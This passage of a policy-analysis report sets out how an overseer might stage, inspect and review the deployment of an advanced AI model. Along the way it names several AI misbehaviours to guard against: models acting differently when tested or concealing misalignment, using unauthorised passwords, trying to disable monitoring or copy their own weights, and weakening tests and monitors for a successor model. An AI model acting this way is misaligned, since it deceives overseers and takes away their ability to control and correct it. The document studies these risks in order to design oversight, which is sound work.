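The overseer can learn some things about M by waiting, and others only after M is deployed. Security researchers will find new ways to attack language models whether or not M is on the market. But nobody can find out how the staff of forty firms will use M on their own files until those firms have it.

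Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) consider a regulator that doesn't know how a firm learns about its own technology. Guerreiro and colleagues report that the paper's robustly optimal policy is a sandbox, or supervised trial, with a quantity limit that the regulator adjusts over time. A robustly optimal policy gives the best guarantee if the regulator's assumptions turn out badly. For M, the limit could be 40 firms until the overseer has seen the results, and then 400. The developer may take every month without incident as a reason to expand, but the overseer doesn't have to judge whether that confidence is justified, because the limit holds until the overseer raises it.

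A first step can also give other people time to prepare. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown weaknesses in the bank's software. The bank repairs the weaknesses it finds, but the attacker needs only one. If the bank gets the AI model first, it can remove weaknesses before an attack begins.

A much simpler calculation shows why each extra month of such a head start reduces the chance of a breach by less than the month before. Suppose the software has eight weaknesses, the bank removes half of those that remain each month, and the attacker later has a 10% chance of finding each remaining weakness. The chance of a breach is 57% without a head start, 34% after one month, 19% after two and 10% after three.

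Gans also considers an attacker that hurries if it expects repairs. Making the bank liable for all the harm can then lead to extra spending on defence that exceeds the harm it prevents, so partial liability may be better. A longer head start calls for at least as much liability as a shorter one, because the bank does more of its work while the attacker is locked out. But delaying wider access also has drawbacks, so a short head start with partial liability can be better. These results hold when the bank's initial exposure is small enough.

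The head start also ends if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. According to Bengio and colleagues, models with downloadable weights lag the most advanced ones by 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks.

The economists disagree more about how to correct a developer's choice than about whether it needs correcting. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a firm would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. Anthropic did so with Mythos in April 2026. Its decision shows that a developer may choose to stage a release, but not that it will choose the right amount. Gans is more optimistic about taxes, and finds in a 2025 paper that Guerreiro and colleagues discuss that taxes set in advance can bring about the best outcome even when harms are uncertain. The two results differ because Guerreiro and colleagues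 assume that the developer's beliefs are private. A developer taxed according to its own published risk estimate would have a reason to publish a low one, so approval in stages looks like the safer choice for AI.

### What a pilot without incidents can show

Fifty organisations try M for a month, each gives it 1,000 tasks, and nothing goes wrong. If every task independently carries a probability *p* of an incident, the chance of no incident in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

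(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

This is the same rule that applied earlier to years of operation. For a pilot of 50,000 tasks, the upper bound is 6 incidents per 100,000 tasks. If M then handles 100 million tasks a day, the pilot's record is consistent with anywhere from zero to 6,000 incidents a day.

To lower the bound to one incident a day, the developer would need 300 million clean tasks, or 6,000 pilots of this size. It can reach that total more easily by growing in stages. After *n* clean tasks, the bound for a step of *k* × *n* tasks is about 3*k* incidents, so the overseer can limit the possible harm by capping *k* at each step.

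| Tasks in the step | Clean tasks before it | Incidents the record leaves room for |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | None | No limit |
| 500,000 | 50,000 | 30 |
| 5 million | 550,000 | 27 |
| 50 million | 5.55 million | 27 |
| 100 million a day | 55.55 million | 5 a day |

The calculation assumes that somebody notices every incident. If monitoring catches only one in ten, 50,000 tasks with no detected incidents are compatible with a true rate of 60 incidents per 100,000 tasks. Better monitoring may then lower the bound with fewer resources than a larger pilot would.

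Tasks in the same organisation also tend to resemble each other. Suppose M fails only with a certain type of database. Each organisation either has that type or doesn't, so its later tasks add almost no information after the first. The pilot then amounts to 50 trials, one per organisation, and about 6% of organisations could still be affected, or 600 out of 10,000 customers. Spreading the same 50,000 tasks over 500 organisations would reduce that to 0.6%.

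An incident doesn't have to end the series. One incident in 50,000 tasks raises the bound from 6 to about 9.5 in 100,000, and a second raises it to 12.6. An overseer that had set a limit of 10 in 100,000 beforehand could accept one minor incident but not two.

No pilot is large enough to measure the rate of catastrophes directly. The overseer can instead count milder events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as M trying a password that nobody gave it. If one in a thousand such attempts would cause serious harm, 50,000 tasks without an attempt suggest serious harm in fewer than 6 in 100 million tasks. But the pilot doesn't test the one-in-a-thousand figure, which may be little more than a guess.

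### When evidence from a small step doesn't carry over

All these figures rest on the assumption that the next step differs from the last only in size, which is often false. The first forty firms probably have security staff and a contract that names who is responsible for M. The first million members of the public will include teenagers, people in crisis and people who paste M's code into a program without reading it. Before July, the developer should therefore give access to some users typical of the next group, even if they are less convenient to work with.

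Attackers can also choose when to act. Someone who knows how to get past M's safeguards gains little by using the method on forty well-guarded firms, and would reveal it by doing so. Suppose the overseer thinks there's a 50% chance that such a method exists. A pilot with no attacks lowers that estimate to 9% if attackers who had the method were 90% likely to use it during the pilot, but only to 47% if they were 10% likely to. The developer can get better evidence by paying hired attackers well for every method they reveal, because then they have no reason to wait.

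Some harms appear only at scale. If every firm runs one copy of M that can negotiate with the others, forty firms form 780 pairs and 10,000 firms form about 50 million, so a 250-fold increase in firms produces a 64,000-fold increase in pairs. Many copies could also make the same mistake on the same day, such as selling the same shares. A pilot with forty copies may not reveal this harm, because forty copies can't move a market. A simulation may help, but it relies on assumptions about how the copies behave together.

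A model may also behave differently when it can tell it's being tested. Bengio and colleagues list two forms of this, understating harmful capabilities and concealing misalignment, and treat abilities that undermine control as a major practical challenge for safety tests. A pilot with real work helps because M has less reason to conclude that it's in a test. But M might recognise a pilot too, for example from monitoring software on the partner's computers. The overseer should compare the pilot's logs with the test results. If M used an unauthorised password in the pilot but never in tests, the safety case needs to include an explanation of the difference before anyone relies on the other tests.

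### Steps in capability

More training can make all this evidence out of date even if the users stay the same. The developer should therefore avoid changing the model and the users at the same time. If it replaces M with M2 on the day of general release and incidents triple, nobody will know whether the new model or the new users caused the increase. It could instead give M2 to twenty of the forty firms, chosen at random, while the other twenty keep M. This takes longer, but the comparison remains valid even if attackers become more active during the trial, because both groups face the same attackers.

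Internal use involves the fewest users of any step but may have the largest consequences, so an overseer that counts only users will approve it too easily. An employee can use M to write security software or design the training of M2. A fault that spreads to M2 this way might remain after the developer switches M off, so internal use doesn't clearly meet the conditions that make a pilot worthwhile.

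On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals about steps in capability. Politicians and developers had been discussing for months whether to "pace" AI, or slow its progress without stopping it. Less than two weeks earlier, Leicht (2026) had complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing of the most advanced models. The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a developer that had trained a much stronger model could not use it to make later models more capable. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland,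 2026), Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the commercial release of advanced models, and their training and use inside companies, if they present an unacceptable risk. These decisions would go through an administrative process. That goes well beyond the draft bill Anthropic circulated earlier, which would have required the Commerce Department to persuade a judge. For the fifth principle, Amodei mentions limits on computing power as one option but prefers capability thresholds set by an agency, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A company could not pass a threshold without matching safeguards.

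In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, propose limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. These limits can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on monitorability, roughly whether people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

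| | What the company has done | What it proposes for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, use of a new model to improve the next | A 14-day wait, as an experiment | A wait of 60 to 90 days by law, which an agency could extend |
| Anthropic, training | Moved the main training run of its next models from November to January at the earliest | Government power to block training |
| Anthropic, release | Paused general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse | Mandatory outside testing and government power to block release |
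| OpenAI, capability | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and decided to publish a measure of their progress | Rising limits on capability, with safeguards demonstrated before each threshold |

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Capabilities research must wait 14 days before using the new model, while safety and security work may use it at once.

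### How OpenAI would measure capability

OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the measure for its thresholds. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives a text of *T* pieces the probability *P*, its perplexity is *P*^(−1/*T*). A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations.

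Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because their models may divide text into different pieces. Two models might both give a 1,000-word passage the probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,500, their perplexities are 10 and 4.6, although both predicted it equally well. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate the measure differently. An overseer could make the results comparable by requiring a score per word on the same secret text. The overseer would still need the other evaluations, because further training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

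Altman called the limit "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The text he wrote with Brockman does not say who would enforce the limit. UA.News notes that it also does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### How much a waiting period achieves

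Amodei's critics mostly object that his waits are too short. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, supports waiting periods and the government's power to block training. But he estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Anthropic's 14-day waits would postpone it by about two weeks if the company kept them up throughout. Its six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

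Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They say the effect is modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Their estimates and Lifland's both come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also describes his figures as highly uncertain.

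A wait can also be useful because people learn things during it, which these estimates don't measure. Suppose an incident takes 30 days on average to come to light, with the same chance of discovery every day. If it happens on the first day, there's a 37% chance that somebody will have discovered it after 14 days, 86% after 60 and 95% after 90. So 14 days is too short for incidents that are slow to discover, such as data theft, though it may be plenty for faults that show up within hours. Either way, the wait is of little use if nobody runs tests during it, so the law would have to say what the developer must examine before the period ends.

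Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block models at capability thresholds, and his group has argued that safety cases aren't the right basis for pacing at present. An overseer can measure computing power without first agreeing with the developer on whether a model is safe, which is an advantage while safety cases have acknowledged gaps. However, such a limit delays harmless research along with dangerous research, and the overseer would still need another way to judge whether M2 is fit for forty firms. An overseer could use both methods, limiting computing power to control the pace of research and requiring a safety case for each deployment.

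The voluntary measures are harder to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company also decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work, so it could keep using a new model during the 14 days by calling the work safety research. The article still considers it likely that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's usage logs could check how it used the model during the 14 days, but distinguishing safety work from capability work would remain a matter of judgement.

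thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a similar worry about the proposed law. A company that wanted to could write a risk assessment that satisfies the rules and reveals little, and mandatory tests achieve nothing unless a bad result has consequences.

Others fear that slowing American companies would let China overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. It concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Withholding finished models from release would probably preserve the lead, since Chinese developers would have less to copy. But a delay before release doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, and the developer can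 keep using the model internally. An overseer that wants more time between M and M2 has to impose the delay before training or internal use.

### A rule for choosing the next step

Before approving a step, the overseer should have written answers to three questions. What does the step find out? How long will that take? What result would stop the series? The right size is the smallest that can provide the answer, and the right interval is the time the answer takes, including the time needed to notice slow harms. For M, the plan might look like this:

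| Step | What it finds out | How long it takes | What stops the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use, without work on M2 | Whether M exceeds its permissions during long tasks | 300,000 logged tasks, for a bound of 1 in 100,000 | Any attempt to switch off monitoring or copy its own weights |
| Forty partners | Whether monitoring catches misuse | 90 days, with hired attackers among the users | The attackers succeed in more than 1% of attempts |
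| General release, at most ten times larger at each stage | Whether ordinary users have more incidents than partners | At each stage, until the tasks are complete and slow harms have had time to appear | An upper bound above the limit set in January |
| M2 for half of the partners | Whether M2 is more dangerous than M in the same work | Until the comparison could reliably detect a doubling of incidents | M2's rate is more than twice M's |

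The numbers are illustrative, and the overseer would have to adjust them to the harm at stake. Stopping the series means the developer can't take the next step until it has explained the result and fixed the fault. In serious cases, the overseer should also end the current step.

If the questions can be taken in any order, the developer should start with the one that has the highest chance of stopping the series per month it takes. Suppose a test of M's monitoring takes one month and has a 40% chance of stopping the series, while a trial with ordinary users takes four months and has a 20% chance. Testing the monitoring first takes 3.4 months on average, compared with 4.8 months if the user trial comes first. It also means that users don't try a system whose monitoring would have failed the test. Developers may prefer the opposite order, because early successes bring in customers, and having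 customers makes a later refusal more painful.

Before a step begins, the overseer should decide which results would stop the rollout, because afterwards almost any incident can be explained as a special case. If the developer can't name a result that would stop it, the step is a small release that doesn't test anything. The overseer should then ask for the safety case for general release straight away and decide on that.

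## Deciding which requests to inspect, and how closely

Each deployment step brings another safety case, and few overseers have the staff to check them all. Rerunning a developer's tests or reading its raw logs also costs money, so a natural rule is to inspect a case only when the expected harm from a false one exceeds the cost of checking it. But a developer can avoid inspection under this rule by making each request small enough that the expected harm stays below that cost.

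### Splitting a request to stay below the threshold

If the safety case for M's whole expansion is false, the harm comes to $100 million. The overseer estimates a 10% chance that the case is false, and an inspection costs $4 million. For simplicity, we assume an inspection always finds a flaw if there is one.

The overseer inspects a single request for the whole expansion because its expected loss is $10 million. If the developer splits the expansion into four equal requests, each has an expected loss of $2.5 million, so the overseer's rule lets it approve all four without inspection, even though the total expected loss is still $10 million. The developer may not be trying to avoid inspection, since a cautious rollout in small steps has the same effect.

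One remedy is for the overseer to keep a running total of the expected losses from everything it has approved since the last inspection, and to inspect when the total passes $4 million. The second request brings the total to $5 million, so the overseer checks the first two cases together, resets the total to zero, and inspects again at the fourth request. Splitting more finely doesn't help the developer. If there were a hundred requests with an expected loss of $0.1 million each, the overseer would still inspect twice, at the 41st and the 82nd.

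The other remedy is to inspect the first request as if the developer had asked for the whole series. All four cases may rely on the same assumption, for instance that the monitoring will detect M's misbehavior. A flaw in that assumption also affects every later case, so finding it in January prevents the full $10 million loss.

The two remedies suit different kinds of flaw. The table adds the harm and the inspection costs, in millions of dollars, for an overseer that never checks a shared assumption twice.

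| Rule for the four requests | One possible flaw, shared by all cases | A separate 10% chance of a flaw in each case |
|---|---|---|
| Never inspect | 10 | 10 |
| Inspect the first as if it were the whole series | 4 | 11.5 |
| Running total, if the overseer can withdraw earlier approvals in time | 4 | 8 |
| Running total, if earlier steps have already done their harm | 6.5 | 13 |

When the cases have separate flaws and the harm is irreversible, keeping a running total is worse than not inspecting, because each inspection costs $4 million and comes in time to prevent only $2.5 million of harm. An overseer can combine the remedies by checking the shared assumptions at the first request and keeping a running total for the new parts of each later case.

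The overseer may not know in January whether more requests will follow. If the developer stops after the first step, the overseer has spent $4 million to avoid an expected loss of $2.5 million. But the inspection is worth its cost if there is more than a 20% chance that the rest of the series will follow, and that chance will usually be much higher for a company that sells access to its models.

The overseer can also choose how closely to inspect each request. Suppose a quick check costs $1 million and finds half of all flaws. For a step with an expected loss of $2.5 million, the check prevents $1.25 million of expected harm, so it's worth doing. A full inspection costs $3 million more and finds the other half, so the extra spending is worthwhile only if the expected loss is above $6 million. Quick checks therefore suit small steps whose flaws are specific to them, and full inspections suit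 assumptions that the whole series relies on. Four quick checks of the same assumption are a poor substitute for one full inspection, because a method that misses a flaw once will probably miss it again.

### Inspecting at random

The 10% chance of a false case was a fixed number in these examples. That makes sense for honest mistakes, but a developer that knowingly submits a false case will consider how likely the overseer is to catch it. Let *G* be the developer's gain from passing a false case, *P* its loss if the overseer catches it, and *p* the chance of an inspection. Compared with submitting an honest case, cheating brings the developer on average

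(1 − *p*)*G* − *pP*

This is negative when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *P*), so a chance of inspection above that threshold deters the developer. Von Stengel (2014) derives a more general version of the threshold in *Recursive Inspection Games*.

If a false case would gain the developer $20 million and getting caught would cost it $60 million, the threshold inspection rate is 20/80, or 25%. On average, cheating loses the developer $4 million if the overseer inspects 30% of requests, but gains it $4 million if the overseer inspects 20%. Inspecting 30% of requests costs the overseer an average of $1.2 million per request, compared with $4 million if it inspects them all.

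This works only if the penalty is large. If the developer risked only a $1 million fine, New York's maximum for a first violation, the threshold would be 95% and the overseer would have to inspect almost everything. Losing its existing approvals would hurt the developer far more.

Splitting a request doesn't defeat random inspection. If the developer divides its request into four, it gains only $5 million from each false case. With the penalty still at $60 million, the threshold falls below 8%. If the penalty shrinks in proportion, to $15 million, the threshold stays at 25%.

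However, a fixed budget of inspections is a weakness. Von Stengel considers an inspector with fewer inspections than periods, and an inspected party who can count the visits. Suppose the overseer has one inspection for four requests, and the penalty is three times the gain. Its best strategy is to give each of the first three requests a 1 in 7 chance of inspection and the last a 4 in 7 chance. Even so, a developer planning one false case can expect to gain 3/7 of *G*, or about $8.6 million, because it can wait to see whether the overseer uses up its inspection. With two inspections, the expected gain falls to $2.2 million.

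The overseer does better to decide at random, separately for each request, whether to inspect it. With a 26% chance each time, it still averages only about one inspection per four requests, but cheating is never worthwhile because the inspections never run out. It needs reserve capacity for the rare year when all four requests are drawn. It can also announce the odds. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who openly commits to a random schedule does better than one who doesn't, because the other side then complies as long as any inspections remain.

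Evidence from nursing homes shows that predictable inspections weaken incentives. American inspectors usually arrive unannounced, but often on a predictable schedule. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that homes made less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approached, and that patients' survival followed the same pattern. They estimate that unpredictable timing could increase effort by the same amount as conducting 12% more inspections. An AI developer chooses when to file a request, so the overseer has to make it unpredictable whether an inspection follows.

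### Why random checks don't prevent honest mistakes

A developer that sincerely believes in a false case doesn't weigh *G* against *P*, because it expects to pass any inspection. If the overseer inspects 30% of cases at random, it finds 30% of the honest mistakes. For the whole expansion of M, the expected loss falls only from $10 million to $7 million. Making the penalty ten times larger wouldn't reduce the loss further unless the developer suspected that it might be wrong and checked its own work more carefully. A heavy penalty could even do harm by discouraging employees from looking for faults they expect to be punished for.

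Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, reach a similar conclusion using a model where firms care about their reputation. They find that random inspections are best for keeping up a firm's effort, while reviews on fixed dates are best when the regulator mainly wants information, as with aircraft safety checks. When both matter, the best policy leaves a firm alone for a while after each inspection. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times, with a constant chance of inspection.

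For AI, this suggests always inspecting before the steps that could do the most damage, and inspecting the rest at random. The guaranteed inspections would find honest mistakes where they matter most, and the random ones would discourage cheating on requests too small to justify a guaranteed inspection.

The overseer also wants to hear about mistakes that the developer finds itself. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a firm that can report its own violations. In the model, inspections on fixed dates achieve the most compliance, and the regulator suspends them while the firm reports that it isn't complying. The case for random inspections is therefore weaker where self-reporting works well. An overseer can encourage reporting by punishing concealed faults much more severely than disclosed ones.

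### How false approvals accumulate

Even a good inspection occasionally passes an unsafe system. If the chance of that is 5% per try and the developer can try ten times, the chance of at least one false approval is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

provided the tries are independent. If the overseer allows only 0.5% per try, the total is 4.9%. Waiting periods between attempts reduce the number of tries, but the overseer still needs a stricter standard for those that remain.

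A stricter standard also rejects more safe systems. If a test with a 5% error allowance passes a safe version of M 80% of the time, the same test with a 0.5% allowance would typically pass it only about 46% of the time. The developer would need nearly 90% more data to get back to 80%.

The overseer can reduce this problem by dividing the allowance unevenly. It could allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first try, 1.25% on the second, 0.625% on the third, and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, however often the developer reapplies. A developer with a good case also faces a much easier test on the first try.

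Drug trials have a similar problem, because each look at the results gives researchers another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. Statisticians use error-spending rules to divide a total allowance for false positives among the planned looks. Berry Consultants' *Alpha Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials* gives the example of a trial with up to 400 patients and earlier looks at 200 and 300. With a total allowance of 2.5%, a common version of the O'Brien-Fleming rule allows about 0.15% at the first look, 0.9% at the second and 2.2% at the last. According to LexBlog, American draft guidance recommends keeping the total at 2.5% and fixing the number and timing of the looks in advance.

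These trials start with the strictest test because there is little data at first. When developers can resubmit a safety case, it makes more sense to use most of the allowance on the first submission, since many developers will never need a second.

### When the tries aren't independent

The three allowances in the trial can add up to about 3.3%, which is more than 2.5%, because the looks overlap. The 400 patients at the end include the 300 from the second look, so a lucky result at one look makes a lucky result at the next more likely, and adding the allowances counts some errors twice. For the same reason, ten evenly spaced looks at growing data, each with a 5% allowance, produce a total error of a little under 20%, compared with 40% for ten independent looks. If a developer sends the same file to an inspector who always gives the same answer, ten tries carry no more risk than one.

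But links between tries can also raise the total chance of false approval. A developer that learns exactly why it failed can adapt its evidence to the test without making M any safer. If the chance of false approval rises from 5% on the first try to 10%, 15% and 20% on the next three, the chance of a false approval within four tries is 42%, compared with 19% if it had stayed at 5% on each try.

The total error can't exceed the sum of the allowances, however the tries are related, so ten tries at 0.5% each have a total error of at most 5%. This holds only if each try stays within its allowance, so the overseer should use new test questions and new attackers each time. It can tell the developer what kind of fault it found, which an honest developer needs to know, but keep the exact test secret.

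The overseer also has to know how many times the developer ran a test, and the developer can do most of those runs in private. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test, a developer that reports only the successful run needs 20 runs on average. At $100,000 a run, a convincing result costs an average of $2 million. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory experiment, participants playing researchers could manipulate the selection of a sample to win an evaluator's approval, and they always benefited from being able to do so.

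An overseer can make this harder by requiring developers to register each test before they run it and by counting missing results as failures. However, the value of registration depends on the overseer's access to the developer's records, because a private trial run does not appear in the register.

### What the choice of tests is worth

A developer can influence the overseer even if it publishes every result. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) take the standard model of an agenda-setter and a veto player and let the agenda-setter design a test. Both players know how the test works, and the agenda-setter must report the result truthfully.

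As before, the fallback is 0, the developer wants 1, and the overseer's loss is the squared distance from its ideal. But here neither side knows that ideal, which depends on facts about the system, so the overseer approves any request that is no more than twice its expected ideal. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the ideal is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range. Suppose that range is −1 to 1, where a negative ideal means that the overseer would prefer less deployment than there is today.

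Without a test, the average ideal is 0 and the overseer refuses every expansion. The developer does best with a test that shows only whether the ideal is above −1/3. M passes with probability 2/3. After a pass, the average ideal is 1/3, so the overseer approves a deployment of 2/3.

Half of these approvals are false. If the overseer knew that its ideal was below 1/3, it would refuse a deployment of 2/3, but the test doesn't separate those cases from the ones where approval is right. The overseer correctly accounts for this. On average, approving leaves it exactly as well off as refusing, so all the benefit goes to the developer.

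The same example with other kinds of evidence shows how much each side gains or loses from the choice of test. The developer's loss is also the square of the distance from its ideal.

| What the overseer learns | Chance of approval | Average deployment | Developer's average loss | Overseer's average gain over refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether M passed the developer's test | 67% | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0 |
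| Its exact ideal, which the developer also knows before it makes the request | 50% | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Its exact ideal, which the developer doesn't know | 33% | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

If the overseer chooses the tests, it gains and the developer loses. The overseer gains slightly more if the developer has to commit to its request before the results are in and doesn't see them, because the developer then can't raise the request to the most the results would justify. An overseer should also ask for scores and raw results instead of a single pass or fail.

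Kim and colleagues find that being able to design the test helps the developer most when the two sides' preferences are far apart. If the overseer's ideal in the example couldn't be lower than −1/3, the developer would do best to run no test. An overseer known to favour a system should therefore expect less evidence, unless it can demand more.

The model doesn't account for the developer knowing more than the overseer at the start, which could help the developer choose a favourable test. It also assumes that the developer can't hide a bad result. If developers can hide bad results, a sensible overseer will trust a pass less, which may hurt honest developers too.

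### Who decides when testing stops

A developer that runs tests one after another can also choose when to stop. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for its own research and publishes the results as they come in. If the company may ask for approval only once, it stops as soon as the evidence is just good enough to get it.

Suppose approving M would gain the overseer $20 million if M is safe and lose it $80 million if it isn't. The overseer breaks even when it's 80% sure that M is safe. If the overseer starts out 60% sure, the developer keeps testing until the overseer is 80% sure and then files its request. One in five systems that reach this point is unsafe, and the expected gain from approving them is zero, so the testing has been worth nothing to the overseer.

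An overseer that can demand more tests will set a higher standard for approval. But the developer pays for those tests, so it gives up sooner when the results are poor, and some safe systems never reach the market. In the table below, the points at which the developer gives up are invented, and the other figures follow from them.

| Confidence the overseer requires | Confidence at which the developer gives up | Chance of approval | Unsafe systems among those approved | Overseer's expected gain |
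|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, when the developer decides when to stop | 20% | 67% | 20% | $0 |
| 95% | 40% | 36% | 5% | $5.5 million |
| 99% | 50% | 20% | 1% | $3.9 million |

Here both the overseer and the developer do better with a standard of 95% than with 99%. Henry and Ottaviani show that, more generally, both sides benefit when the overseer can commit to a slightly lower standard before testing begins. An overseer that can't commit keeps asking for a little more evidence, because the developer pays for it. The developer expects this and abandons some promising systems.

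They compare these arrangements with the history of American drug regulation. Early in the twentieth century, companies largely decided for themselves when to sell a drug. After a toxic medicine killed about 106 people, Congress passed a law in 1938 that required safety data before marketing, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more. Amendments in 1962 strengthened its control over trials, and today the agency can be seen as committing to a standard before the research starts.

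It is less clear whether society as a whole gains from strict oversight. When research is free and delay does no harm, an overseer that sets the standard eliminates all errors. When research is expensive enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that it can be better to let the developer decide when to stop researching. The overseer ignores the developer's research costs and its profit from approval, so it demands too much evidence.

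In the example, if approval is worth $30 million to the developer, the two sides' combined gains, before the cost of testing, are $20 million when the developer decides, $16.4 million with a 95% standard and $10 million with a 99% standard. Letting the developer decide gives the highest total here, but that depends on the overseer having counted all the harm. If an unsafe M would actually cost $200 million, the total falls to $4 million when the developer decides, and the 95% standard is best, with $14.2 million against $9.8 million for the 99% standard.

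With advanced AI, the overseer has quite likely missed some of the harm, particularly to people who never used the system. That is a good reason not to let the developer decide when to stop, at least for steps that could cause a catastrophe. For a small step that's easy to reverse, expensive tests may cost more than they save.

The overseer could also pay for part of the testing, perhaps with money from a fee on all developers. Developers would then have less reason to abandon a promising system early, and the overseer would have to consider whether one more test was worth its price. The overseer should not pay for all of the testing, because a developer that pays nothing for tests has no reason to stop testing a system that will probably never be safe enough.

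## Reviewing a safety case that builds on an earlier one

When the developer asks in December to replace M with M2, its safety case will repeat much of what the overseer approved in July. Reusing old work is reasonable, and most of it may still be right. But some claims that were true of M may be false of M2, and the overseer can't tell which ones from the wording, because it hasn't changed.

A good order for the review is to establish what has changed, list the claims the developer has carried over, check whether the evidence for those claims still applies, review the new claims, and then reassess the top-level claim as a whole. A reviewer who starts with the new claims will probably treat the old ones as settled.

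### What has changed, and which old evidence survives

Even if the developer describes M2 as M with more training, the model's behaviour also depends on the software, tools and people around it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) models a deployed system as eleven components. DeepMind's tests had covered only one, the language model itself. The others included its memory, its access to tools, the monitors and the staff who can stop it.

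For the December request, the reviewer's list of changes might be:

- Model: M2's further training used 15% of the computing power of M's original run.
- Tools: M could search the web. M2 can also run programs and keep notes from one session to the next.
- Users: the customers are the same, but M2 can work alone for eight hours, so they will watch it less.
- Safeguards: the developer has replaced the monitoring program with a cheaper one.

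The first change alone invalidates the April case, which was valid only until further training used more than a tenth of the original computing power. The developer can still reuse parts of it, but must show that the old evidence for each part applies to the new system.

| Claim carried over | Evidence from M | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't give a novice working help with a biological weapon | Biologists scored M's answers | No, the biologists have to score M2's answers |
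| Monitoring catches customers who attempt a cyberattack | Hired attackers failed to get past it | No, both the monitor and the model are new |
| Staff can check every alert on the day it arrives | M caused 200 alerts a day | Only if M2 causes about as many |
| The developer can cut off all access within an hour | A drill in June | Yes, if the servers and the procedure are the same |

To fill in the last column, the reviewer needs to know which versions of the model and monitor each test used. The reviewer can't tell this from a safety case that includes only a phrase like "testing showed".

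M may also have helped build the tests for M2. The DeepMind reviewers describe how a model that writes a company's code could weaken its tests or monitors, leaving a gap for a more capable successor to exploit. They rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but rising. The reviewer should therefore ask who wrote each important test, and repeat the most important ones with tools that M did not help build or modify.

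The reviewer next examines the new claims, such as a claim that no customer can read the notes M2 keeps for another customer. The most serious problem here may be a missing claim, so the reviewer should write down the ways M2 could cause harm before reading the developer's list, and then compare the two.

### The top-level claim as a whole

A new safety case can depend far more on a claim than the earlier one did, even if the claim hasn't changed. Suppose the overseer was 95% sure that M couldn't help a novice make a biological weapon, and expected the filter on such questions to fail against one determined attacker in ten. The chance that such an attacker got working help was 0.5%. If M2 does have the ability, the chance is 10%, twenty times higher, although the filter is the same and passes the same test.

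A reviewer who judges each carried-over claim to be almost certainly true hasn't shown that the whole case is, because small doubts add up. If the case rests on twelve such claims, and each is 98% likely to hold for M2, there's a 22% chance that at least one fails, assuming the doubts are independent.

### When reviewing the changes is enough

A complete review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. At that rate, an overseer that received four requests a year from a single developer would need sixteen person-months a year to review them. Reviewing only the changes is enough if the reviewer can identify every claim the changes affect and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on those claims.

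| Change | What to review |
|---|---|
| Faster servers, with the same model and safeguards | The change |
| A filter that should block everything the old one did, and more | The change, with the old tests repeated |
| A small update within limits the overseer set in advance | The change, until the updates together reach the limit |
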